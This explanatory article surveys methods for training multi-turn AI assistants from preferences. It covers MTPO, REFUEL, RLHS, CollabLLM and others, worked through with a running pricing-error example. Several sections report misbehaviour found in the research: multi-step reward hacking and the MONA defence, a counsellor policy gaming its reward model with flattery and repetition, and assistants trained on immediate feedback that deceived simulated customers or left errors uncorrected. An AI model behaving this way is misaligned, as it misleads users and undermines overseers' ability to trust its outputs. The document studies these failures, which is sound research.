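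- Q*(p, y) is the total to expect if the assistant first gives reply y and then continues in the best possible way.
- A*(p, y) = Q*(p, y) − V*(p) is the optimal advantage of reply y. It is zero for the best reply and negative for any other.

If judges choose between replies by their optimal advantage, A*, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to their choices recovers A* up to a constant for each prefix. The highest-scoring reply is then also the best one for the rest of the conversation. Choosing it requires no search over later turns, because the judges' choices already take those turns into account.

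This also changes what the cancellation means. The difference between two advantages is Q*(p, A) − Q*(p, B), so V*(p), the value of having reached the prefix, cancels. V*(p) doesn't affect which reply is better at this turn, because it is the same whatever the policy says next. It did matter to the choice one turn earlier, and a judge who thought ahead would have included it when comparing $312 with $322.

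Suppose a conversation scores 10 points if every figure is right, 9 if the assistant makes the slip and corrects it, and 0 if the error stands. After the slip, the correction has an optimal advantage of 0 and "$78 each" has one of −9. For the first reply, $322 has an optimal advantage of 0 and $312 has one of only −1, because optimal advantage is calculated as if the assistant will correct itself later. If the actual assistant corrects itself only one time in five, the average score after the slip is 1.8, so the slip lowers the expected score by 8.2 points instead of 1. Optimal advantage therefore understates how bad an error is for a model that rarely corrects its errors.

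### What this requires of judges

Judges first have to consider what might follow the reply they are judging. The evidence that people do so comes from much simpler tasks. In an example from Knox and colleagues, two short paths across a grid lose the same number of points, but only one leads towards the goal. Someone who added up the points would be indifferent, while most people would presumably choose the path towards the goal. An earlier paper by the same group, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), found that people's choices were better explained by assuming they consider where a path leads than by assuming they add up rewards. The goal is visible on a grid, but a judge of dialogue has to guess what the user will say next. Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest reply, which left them to decide whether to consider later turns.

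Judges also have to be right about what will follow. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that if a judge's beliefs are wrong, an algorithm that treats the judge's choices as reflecting optimal advantages can infer the wrong goals. For instance, scores learned from a judge who trusts the $312 total would be accurate only for a conversation in which that total was right.

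Marklund and Van Roy propose modelling each choice as based on the reward so far plus the judge's own estimate of the reward still to come. This method separates what judges want from what they believe, and in simulations it recovered the right goals from choices based on mistaken beliefs. It should help most with judges' errors about where a conversation is heading, but a judge who misread the reply itself would still mislabel it.

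Training judges to look ahead has had limited success. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught people to compare paths in a grid game by how far each fell short of the best possible play. The participants' choices moved towards that standard in the same game, but not when they later judged a different one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the calculation was too tiring. A simpler rule, adding up the points, did carry over. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings but not others.

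Covariate shift would remain even if the judges had perfect foresight. Choosing the highest-scoring reply is optimal only where the scores are accurate, and they may be inaccurate when the policy reaches dialogue prefixes unlike any the judges saw.

There is also a safety argument for leaving foresight to the judges. To prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent to maximize only the reward for its next step, while an overseer who considers the future decides how much to approve of that step. An assistant trained on how satisfied users are at the end of a conversation could learn to phrase an early answer so that nobody checks it. If it were trained on the next step alone, it would gain nothing from doing this unless the overseer approved of that answer. *MONA* also requires the overseer to base approval on a forecast, not on what happened next,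 because feedback from real outcomes could bring the reward hacking back. The drawback is that an overseer who fails to foresee the harm of a wrong total cannot use the rest of the conversation to revise that judgement.

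## Comparing whole conversations and assigning credit to turns

A judge who compares finished conversations can see the harm of a wrong total in the later messages, and so does not have to predict it. But the judge makes only one judgement, which covers every reply, so training has to assign credit to the individual replies.

### Dialogue as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning treats a dialogue as a series of decisions. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the assistant's complete reply. The user's answer, which the assistant can influence but not choose, produces the next state. At the end, a reward model scores the conversation or a judge compares it with another one.

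The Q-function measures how good a reply is, given what is likely to follow. If R is the reward for the finished conversation and π is the policy, then

Q^π(p, y) = the average of R when the assistant gives reply y after prefix p and then follows π to the end

The average runs over the messages the user might send and the replies the policy might give. Q^π is therefore based on how the assistant actually continues, including any failure to correct itself, rather than on the best possible continuation, as Q* was in the previous section.

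Q-values therefore go out of date as the policy changes. In the earlier example, the scores were 10 for no slip, 9 for a corrected slip and 0 for an uncorrected one. If the assistant corrects itself one time in five, the $312 reply has a Q-value of 1.8, which is 8.2 points below the score for no slip. If training raises that rate to four in five, the Q-value rises to 7.2 and the gap shrinks to 2.8 points.

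The simplest training methods don't estimate Q-values at all. They give every reply in a conversation the same credit, namely the conversation's reward minus the average for a group of conversations with the same start. For a group of four with an average of 4.75, the credits are:

| Conversation | Reward | Credit for each reply |
|---|---|---|
| "$322", then "$80.50 each" | 10 | +5.25 |
| "$312", then a correction | 9 | +4.25 |
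| "$312", then "$78 each" | 0 | −4.75 |
| "$312", then "$78 each" | 0 | −4.75 |

In the conversation with the correction, training makes both the correction and the slip more likely. Over the whole group, the credits for "$312" still add up to −5.25, so the policy becomes less likely to make the slip. But if the group had contained only one corrected and one uncorrected conversation, the credits for the slip would have cancelled out. Giving every reply in a conversation equal credit works on average, but it can take many conversations to distinguish a good reply from the replies around it.

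Preferences between whole dialogues have the same weakness, as *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) notes.

### Playing the policy against itself

Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), the method of Shani and colleagues, learns from preferences between whole conversations. They prefer these to judgements of single replies because a reply can look bad at first but turn out well, as when a seller opens a negotiation with a high price.

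MTPO trains by self-play. The current policy holds two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model estimates how likely a judge is to prefer one to the other. Because this model takes both conversations as input, it can represent preferences that no set of Bradley–Terry scores can fit, such as those of a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. With such preferences, there may be no policy with the highest score. MTPO instead searches for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

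Its Q-function replaces the reward with a chance of winning:

Q(p, y) = the probability that a conversation continuing from p with reply y beats a new conversation by the same policy, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model

The new conversation begins at the first message, not at p, so it may not contain the slip. Unlike a last-turn comparison, this one therefore reflects how good it was to reach p.

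Suppose that half of an assistant's conversations about the chairs have the right total, a tenth have a corrected slip and the rest have an uncorrected one. Suppose also that judges prefer a conversation with no slip to a corrected one 70% of the time and to an uncorrected one 95% of the time, and prefer a corrected one to an uncorrected one 90% of the time. Ignoring the drift penalty, the Q-values are:

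| Reply | Q-value |
|---|---|
| "$322" as the first reply | 0.70 |
| "$312" as the first reply | 0.30 |
| A correction after "$312" | 0.56 |
| "$78 each" after "$312" | 0.24 |

These values favour both avoiding the slip and correcting it. The update then shifts probability towards replies with higher Q-values:

π_new(y | p) ∝ μ(y | p)^(αη) × π_old(y | p)^(1 − αη) × e^(ηQ(p, y))

Here μ is the starting model, η is the step size and α controls how close the policy stays to μ. The first two factors mix the starting model with the current policy, and the last gives more weight to replies that lead to winning conversations. Shani and colleagues prove that these updates converge to the Nash equilibrium when the policy can adjust its probabilities separately for every prefix.

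The version for language models is an approximation. It trains a second network, called a value model, to predict the conversation's outcome from each prefix. A reply earns credit if the value model predicts a better outcome after it than before it. In a variant, MTPO-τ, a mixture of the current policy and the starting model generates the conversations. Shani and colleagues suspect that this helps because it makes the two conversations differ more, so comparing them is more informative.

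### The Education Dialogue experiment

To test MTPO, Shani and colleagues built a task in which a teacher explains a topic to a student who has a preferred way of learning, such as hands-on activities. The teacher doesn't know this preference at the start. The researchers used example dialogues written by Google's Gemini Ultra to train small T5 language models to play both parts. Gemini also provided the preference data by choosing between conversations, so both the student and the judge were language models.

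The researchers compared their methods with two single-turn baselines. In the first, Gemini saw two possible teacher replies to the same dialogue and predicted which would lead to a better interaction. In the second, the dialogue continued to the end from each reply, and the judge compared the two finished dialogues.

The table shows how often Gemini preferred the first method's conversations. Each comparison used 1,000 conversations. "Single-turn RLHF" is the baseline that relied on Gemini's predictions. "Multi-turn RLHF" uses a Bradley–Terry reward for the finished conversation instead of self-play.

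| Comparison | Model with 770 million parameters | Model with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF | 72% | 95% |
| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 71% | 86% |

(The paper's figure for the reverse of the 95% comparison is 6.9%, which implies 93%.)

The margins depend on the judge. When the judge was Flan-T5 XL, a much smaller model than Gemini, single-turn RLHF lost to multi-turn RLHF in 60% of comparisons and to MTPO-τ in 65%. Gemini supplied the training preferences as well as judging, so its verdicts measure how well each method learned those preferences. Shani and colleagues accept this and say the goal of the task is agreement with Gemini, not with people.

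The single-turn approach did not improve when preferences were based on how each reply turned out rather than on predictions. With Flan-T5 as judge, the model trained on completed continuations beat the one trained on predictions in only 49% of comparisons. Shani and colleagues suggest that estimates of a reply's value become biased as the policy changes. They add that single-turn preferences compare only replies to the same dialogue, not different paths through the conversation.

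The experiment provides little evidence about mistakes because Gemini's instructions did not mention accuracy. Gemini was told to favour teachers who were clear and enthusiastic and who encouraged questions, and explicitly told to disregard whether the student had understood the topic. A teacher could therefore win despite giving the wrong date for the French Revolution, and would not necessarily gain anything by correcting it.

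### Two endings from one prefix

REFUEL, the method of Gao and colleagues, assigns credit without a value model. The current policy talks to a simulated user, and the algorithm picks a turn at random. The policy then writes two different replies at that turn and continues the conversation from each, producing two continuations called rollouts. A reward model scores both finished conversations, and the algorithm attributes the difference between the scores to the two replies at the chosen turn.

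This works because the average score of the rollouts from a reply is that reply's Q-value. The difference between two scores, R − R′, is therefore an unbiased estimate of the difference between two Q-values. REFUEL adjusts the policy to bring the following two sides as close together as possible:

(1/η) × [ln(π_new(y | p) / π_old(y | p)) − ln(π_new(y′ | p) / π_old(y′ | p))] ≈ R − R′

If the two conversations score 0.9 and 0.4 and η is 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. The update should then multiply the odds of the better reply against the worse one by e^0.5, or about 1.65. If the policy was equally likely to give either reply, it will now choose the better one about 62% of the time when choosing between the two.

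A single pair of rollouts can be misleading. For the assistant that corrects itself one time in five, the scores of rollouts from "$322" and "$312" differ by 1 point when it corrects the slip and by 10 when it does not. Over many pairs, the average difference approaches 8.2 points, which is the slip's true average effect on this assistant's score.

The policy also has to produce a correction before REFUEL can reward it. After an error, a pair of replies can teach the policy to prefer correcting itself only when exactly one of the two replies makes the correction. If the policy corrects itself one time in five, this happens in 32% of pairs, but if it does so one time in fifty, it happens in only 4%. Gao and colleagues' theoretical guarantee has a similar limit, because it compares REFUEL only with policies whose prefixes and replies the current policy sometimes produces.

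In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-it, with Llama-3.1-70B-it simulating the user. The baselines used DPO and REBEL, an earlier method by the same group that fits reward differences between two replies. GPT-4 compared each method's conversations with those of the original 8B model on 500 test prompts. The table gives the win rate at each turn.

| Method | Source of prefixes | Turns trained | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
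|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Recorded dialogues | Last | 56.2 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| DPO | Current policy | Last | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| DPO | Recorded dialogues | Any | 57.4 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| REBEL | Recorded dialogues | Last | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL | Current policy | Last | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
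| REBEL | Recorded dialogues | Any | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, second round | Current policy | Any | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| 70B model, for comparison | – | – | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

REFUEL's advantage begins at the third turn. At the first turn it does worse than several baselines, which is a reasonable tradeoff for a method that optimizes the whole conversation. It beats the 70B model at the fourth and fifth turns, though not on average. Using the policy's own prefixes, which reduces covariate shift, seems to add one to three points, and so does training for later turns. These gains are small for a test of this size, since a win rate based on 500 comparisons can vary by about four points in either direction by chance.

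Gao and colleagues also ran a simpler test that took the user's questions from recorded dialogues, so they did not depend on the assistant's answers. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the untrained model on Anthropic's data and 79.6% on UltraInteract, a set of reasoning dialogues. The best baselines won 80.2% and 73.4%. But on UltraInteract, REBEL trained on later turns from recorded prefixes won only 34.4%, so looking ahead to later turns can do serious harm when the prefixes come from someone else's conversations. The test also poorly represents how people deal with errors, because a user whose questions are fixed in advance never objects to a wrong answer.

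### Learning from logged conversations

REFUEL needs a simulated user to finish every conversation. *Iterative Policy Optimization* describes IterPO, a method that instead uses completed conversations from a deployed assistant. IterPO labels each reply with the total reward that followed it and trains a model to predict these labels, which gives an estimate of Q^π. Ordinary single-turn reinforcement learning can then use the predictions as rewards. The developer deploys the improved policy, collects new conversations and repeats the process.

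The paper proves that a new policy's conversations will be at least as good on average as the old policy's if, after every prefix, its replies have at least as high an average Q-value. Single-turn training can therefore improve a multi-turn policy if the score accounts for later turns. In practice the Q-values are estimates, reliable only for the kinds of replies that appear in the logs. If the deployed assistant almost never admits a mistake, the logs will contain too few admissions to estimate their value.

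IterPO outperformed single-turn and multi-turn baselines in six simulated negotiation tasks. For real assistants, the paper suggests using outcomes such as resolved support issues and purchases. Rewarding purchases could discourage honesty, because a customer who never discovers a pricing error may be more likely to buy than one who has just read a correction.

### Giving each turn its own reward

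Trying several replies at every turn and finishing all the resulting conversations would show directly which turn mattered. *MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional support dialogue, rejects this approach because the number of conversations grows exponentially with the number of turns. Four replies at each of five turns would produce 1,024 conversations. It instead combines an immediate reward for each reply with the total reward from that turn onwards.

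*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a conversation's final reward among its turns. The method, ITPO, compares a fixed language model with one trained on finished conversations and their rewards. Each token's score depends on how much more probable the trained model makes it than the fixed one does. The researchers train the model so that the sum of all token scores predicts the final reward, then add up the scores within each turn.

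A normalized version converts the turn scores into shares of the final reward:

share of turn k = e^(s_k / η) / (e^(s_1 / η) + … + e^(s_K / η))

Here s_k is the score of turn k, K is the number of turns, and η now controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. Suppose three turns have scores of 1, 0 and 0, η is 1, and the final reward is 0.9. The first turn receives about 0.52 and the others about 0.19 each. A very small η would give almost all the reward to the highest-scoring turn, while a very large one would divide it almost equally.

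Wang, Chen and colleagues tested ITPO with a simulated user on mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical recommendations. They report that it consistently outperformed baselines that gave all turns equal credit or asked a language model to divide the credit. In one tutoring conversation, the first reply, which dealt with an ambiguity in the student's question, had the highest score from the 20th training step on, while the scores of individual tokens kept fluctuating. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes ITPO as competitive with separately trained turn-level value models while using a fraction of the computation.

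The normalized shares are never negative when the final reward is positive. If a conversation with a corrected mistake ends well, the turn containing the mistake gets some of the credit, although a good scoring model should make its share small. Training then compares this share with those of other conversations at the same turn, so a small share can still discourage the mistake.

Other methods use evidence from each turn instead of dividing up the final result. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) trains an assistant to ask useful questions. Each question earns credit for the information it immediately brings out, up to a limit, and for the estimated value of the position it leads to. *EIBench* (2026), on managing a user's emotions, bases credit on changes in the simulated user's emotional state and attitude after each reply. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) combines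 credit from the user's next message with a verified reward for completing the task.

Rewarding each turn by the user's reaction could discourage a model from correcting its errors. A user who has not noticed the wrong total may be pleased with "$78 each" and annoyed to learn that the earlier figure was wrong. Leaving the error alone may then earn more reward than correcting it, unless a check on the final answer outweighs the reactions.

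Turn rewards need not change how the whole conversation is judged. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) sets the credits for the turns in a dialogue so that their average equals the credit for the whole dialogue. A good turn in a poor conversation can then receive more credit than the turns around it. The paper uses this method to train a simulated user, but the arithmetic would be the same for an assistant.

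### Reward models that have seen differences across turns

Any method of dividing credit among turns needs a sound reward. MUSIC (Li and colleagues, December 2025) generates pairs of conversations that differ across several turns, which most preference datasets lack.

Starting from a prefix in an existing dataset, Gemini 1.5 Pro plays both the user and the assistant for up to five more turns, producing two versions of the conversation. In the preferred version, it answers the user's messages normally. In the rejected version, it changes each message into a related but different request, writes a good answer to that request, and uses that answer as the reply to the original message. The changed request does not appear in the finished conversation, so the assistant seems to keep slightly misunderstanding the user. The method doesn't need a judge to choose between the versions because it makes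 one worse on purpose.

Li and colleagues added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. To test it, they had an assistant write 2, 4 or 8 candidate replies at each of three turns and continued with the one the reward model scored highest. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the resulting conversations better than those produced using a reward model trained without the new pairs, and the gap generally widened with more candidates. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.2% on RewardBench, which mostly tests single replies, and from 78.6% to 82.5% on its reasoning questions.

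Gemini wrote the training conversations and also judged the test, so part of the improvement may reflect Gemini's preferences. The pairs are also poorly suited to teaching a reward model about correction. The rejected assistant answers the wrong question at every simulated turn, while the preferred assistant is given no deliberate errors to correct. A reward model trained on these pairs can learn to penalize persistent misunderstanding without learning to score a conversation higher when a mistake in it is corrected.

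### Exploiting the reward over several turns

A policy optimized too hard against a reward model can still exploit its flaws. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, from October 2026, tested whether multi-turn training prevents this. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model as a counsellor, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. They tracked actual quality with MindEval, a benchmark in which a language model rates ten-turn conversations with simulated patients on a scale of 1 to 6.

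In single-turn training, the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by step 200, while the reward model's score kept rising. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. One such reply may be harmless, but a reward model that scores replies to recorded conversations cannot detect that the policy starts most of its replies this way.

Multi-turn training could plausibly have fixed the problem, because the repetition would appear in the prefix. The policy wrote up to four replies per conversation, with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash playing the patient. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the average score became the reward for the whole rollout, so every reply in it received the same credit.

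MindEval scores again rose at first and then declined, while the reward model's scores kept rising. In a parallel run, a separate language model examined samples of the policy's conversations and wrote penalties for tricks that seemed to raise the reward model's scores. It found 13 such tricks over 195 steps, including asking several questions at once, repeating at length what the patient had already said, and praising ordinary remarks as great insights. Some of these had also appeared in single-turn training. With the penalties, MindEval scores stayed high.

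The reward in this set-up was an average of scores for single replies, so it does not test whole-conversation preferences. A model that compares complete dialogues, like the one in MTPO, might detect repetition more easily, but it is also a learned approximation of a judge and could have its own flaws. Retraining the reward model on about 15,000 additional pairs that targeted the tricks from the single-turn run did not solve the problem either, because the policy learned mostly different tricks.

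A policy may learn easier ways to score well than being correct. If judges reward warmth and praise more reliably than they notice a wrong total, training over more turns creates more opportunities to earn reward through warmth without adding any incentive to recheck the sum.

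## Judging a reply after seeing what followed

Judging a reply after seeing what followed falls between judging single replies on their own and judging whole conversations. The label applies to one reply, so there is less need to work out which replies deserve credit for the outcome, and the judge doesn't have to guess how the user will react. In most of this research, a language model simulates the user.

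### Double-turn preferences

In May 2024, Zhang and colleagues asked several commercial models, "Who is the highest paid football player?" GPT-4 named two soccer players, Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, and Gemini named Joe Burrow, an American football quarterback. Neither reply included a question about which sport the user meant.

A judge who sees only the first reply may prefer such a guess to a question, so the double-turn procedure gives the question a chance to pay off:

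1. The model writes six possible clarifying questions. If it is also learning when to ask, it writes one direct answer as well.
2. The researchers create a simulated user for each answer that human annotators had accepted for the original query. Each user has one of these answers in mind.
3. Every simulated user responds to every clarifying question.
4. The model reads each response and gives that user a final answer.
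5. Each candidate's score is the share of users whose expected answer exactly matches the answer they received. A direct answer goes to all users unchanged.
6. The candidate with the higher score becomes the preferred reply in a DPO pair. If a direct answer and a question tie, the direct answer wins.

Suppose one user means soccer and another means American football. The last question in the table is an invented example of an unhelpful question.

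| First reply | Soccer fan | American football fan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cristiano Ronaldo" | Satisfied | Not satisfied | 0.5 |
| "Do you mean soccer or American football?" | Satisfied | Satisfied | 1.0 |
| "Do you mean this year or last year?" | Satisfied | Not satisfied | 0.5 |

The useful question scores higher than the direct answer, while the useless one only ties with it, and ties go to the direct answer. When a query has only one reading, a correct direct answer scores 1.0 and no question can score higher. A model trained this way should therefore ask only when asking helps. Zhang and colleagues do not score a third option, naming the best-paid player in each sport, and leave such replies to future work.

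The test of the method used 1,960 factual questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. The table gives F1 scores, which are higher when a system covers more of the expected answers and lower when it gives wrong ones. Every model below the first row always asks a clarifying question, so these scores reflect how useful the questions were, not whether the model could identify when to ask.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
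|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, then DPO with a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| The same, then DPO with double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn preferences beat the single-turn reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points, but the two sets of labels also came from different sources. The single-turn labels came from Starling-RM-7B-alpha, an off-the-shelf reward model trained on general comparisons between replies, while the double-turn labels came from checking final answers against a list of correct ones. A fairer test would give the same judge the same answer list and vary only whether the judge saw the continuation.

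Another of their variants suggests that looking ahead is not enough by itself. It ranked questions by the probability the model assigned to the expected answers after the user's response, so it used both the continuation and the answer list. It scored 35.9 on Llama 3 and 31.5 on Gemma, but only 27.2 on Llama 2, which is below the single-turn reward model.

Clarifying questions also helped on unambiguous queries, where Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 after double-turn training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that questions can help a model recover correct answers in general. However, GPT-4 played the user in these tests and knew the expected answer. The researchers counted its reply as a failure if it contained that answer, but a reply can narrow down the possibilities without stating the answer. Real users know what they mean but usually don't know the answer, so they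 may give less help.

A version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering asked about 56% of the time and scored 24.3. Its decisions to answer directly were 61.9% accurate, compared with 55.4% for random choices at the same rate. But its choices matched human labels of which queries were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. The model seems to have learned more about when it could answer correctly than about when people would find a query ambiguous.

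### Foresight and hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies how an assistant's reply can distort the judge's expectations. Its method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows the judge a simulated outcome of the advice before asking for feedback.

The method rests on a distinction between two ways of estimating utility, meaning how much the user gains by acting on the advice:

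- Foresight value is the expected utility according to what the judge believes after the conversation.
- Hindsight value is the expected utility according to a world model, a language model that simulates outcomes without relying on what the assistant told the user.

A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale has it. If the assistant falsely claims that the cheapest one does, the customer buys it and expects a utility of 1, but the true utility is −1. If the assistant honestly says that none of them does, the customer buys nothing, for a utility of 0. The lie therefore scores higher than the honest reply when judged by foresight (1 against 0), but lower when judged by hindsight (−1 against 0).

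Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop to study this problem. The assistant saw a table with the price and eight features of three products, with some entries marked "not specified". The customer could not see the features, needed a particular one, and preferred to pay less. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, who talked to the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy, and judged which shop gave better service. With immediate feedback, the customer made this judgment just after the conversations. With partial hindsight, the customer first learned whether the purchased product had the required feature.

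The researchers measured true utility as follows:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

If suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the dearer one scores 0.77.

With immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose during training while their true utility fell. The table shows the final results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model.

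| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

No outcome scores below −1 and only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Yet they were almost completely satisfied when the conversation ended.

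Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Participants chose what to ask from a short list, read pregenerated replies and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
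| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People could not tell the assistants apart until they learned the outcome, so a last-turn comparison would have shown almost no difference between an assistant that misled its customers and one that mostly did not. However, participants could not question the assistant about doubtful claims, so a real shopper might catch some of the false ones.

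The effects also carried over to tests unrelated to shopping. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, training with hindsight improved accuracy, while training with immediate feedback reduced it. On the hallucination tasks in TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight. This suggests that a model can learn a more general habit of accuracy from judgements of outcomes, although none of these tests measures whether it corrects something it said earlier.

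Judging a reply by real outcomes guards against an assistant that can talk the judge into a false belief. *MONA* seems to give conflicting advice, to rely on an overseer's forecasts instead, but it addresses a different risk, that the assistant can manipulate what the judge later sees. In the shop, the assistant can't change whether a television has 8K resolution, but it might be able to influence an outcome such as the customer's mood a week later.

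### When the simulation is wrong

World models make mistakes, so a simulated outcome may differ from what would really happen. Liang and colleagues argue that these mistakes don't depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant has no incentive to try to influence them. For example, a false claim about a television may raise the customer's hopes, but it can't improve the television's screen in the simulation.

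When the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B, replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model, true utility with PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. But the shop is an easy case because the outcome depends on a feature listed in a table. A world model that had to predict the effects of medical or legal advice could be wrong much more often.

The assistant can still learn the world model's errors even if it has no incentive to distort them. If the world model consistently overestimates how long a certain laptop lasts, training will favour recommending that laptop. The world model doesn't need access to the conversation, but the simulated customer does, because it decides what to buy, so the assistant could still learn phrases that persuade the simulated customer but would not persuade a person.

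Training with partial hindsight can also leave omissions uncorrected. In a failure case reported by Liang and colleagues, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770. An assistant trained with partial hindsight described the $950 model as the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. Its racks were adjustable, so the customer, who never learned about the cheaper model, had no reason to complain. The purchase scored 0.81 instead of 1 on the researchers' measure. Hindsight can reveal a false claim about the chosen option, but not necessarily one about the others.

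Showing the judge more of the future helps in principle. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the part of the future beyond N steps can change the comparison between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 3.1 points for 10 steps and 0.05 points for 50. The calculation assumes the judge sees accurate outcomes, so the limit covers the harm from stopping early but not the harm from a poor simulation.

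### Rewarding a reply by its simulated future

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, also look ahead from a single reply, but they calculate a reward instead of asking a judge to choose. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a goal, such as producing a particular document, and continues the conversation several times from each candidate reply. The reward for the reply is

MR(reply) = the average of R* over the simulated continuations

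R* = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + an AI judge's rating of engagement

The multiturn-aware reward (MR) is a Q-value estimated from rollouts that stop early. Wu and colleagues used three rollouts of up to two exchanges each in their main experiments.

The task success term, like other checks on a final answer, does not favour an open correction over a silent one, and an open correction uses more tokens. For programming and mathematics, the penalty λ was 0.0005 per token, so a 60-token explanation of a mistake would lower the reward by 0.03 points. The explanation raises the reward overall only if it improves the solution or the engagement rating enough to outweigh this small penalty.

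In one example, a simulated user asked for a function to split a text file into words. One reply provided code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. Another asked about the user's preferences first. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, but the multiturn-aware reward was much higher for the question because the assistant could write the right code afterwards.

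Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in several ways. The table compares the original model, the same model prompted to ask questions, and the version trained by DPO on newly simulated conversations.

| Model | Document similarity (BLEU) | Programs passing tests | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM, online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

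The gains are small in absolute terms. On the 200 mathematics problems, the four-point gap over the prompted model is a difference of eight problems and could be due to chance.

Another of their experiments isolates the effect of looking ahead better than the comparison by Zhang and colleagues does, because the source of the labels stayed the same. On document editing, Wu and colleagues kept the same measures of success, length and engagement but changed how many future exchanges counted toward the reward. Counting one to three future exchanges produced better results than rewarding only the immediate reply, and counting two gave a good balance between benefit and cost. All the users were simulated, though.

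CollabLLM training made a model ask for clarification more often, both when it was needed and when it wasn't. On Abg-CoQA, a set of ambiguous and unambiguous questions about short texts, a CollabLLM model trained only on programming conversations asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the original model. But the share of unambiguous questions it answered directly fell from 90.4% to 72.3%. Overall, the model became better at distinguishing the two kinds of question.

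Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with one of the assistants. People who used CollabLLM reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original model. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while another said CollabLLM had asked for information they had already given it.

### Simulated users and real ones

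A follow-up by Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, suggests that such gains depend on which simulated user the assistant trains with. The team trained otherwise identical assistants with different simulated users. One was a language model instructed to act like a person, as in CollabLLM. Another was the same model after further training on messages that people had written to ChatGPT. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side, following the protocol of Wu and colleagues.

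| Comparison, as judged by people | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator against no training | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Simulator trained on real messages against no training | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Simulator trained on real messages against role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

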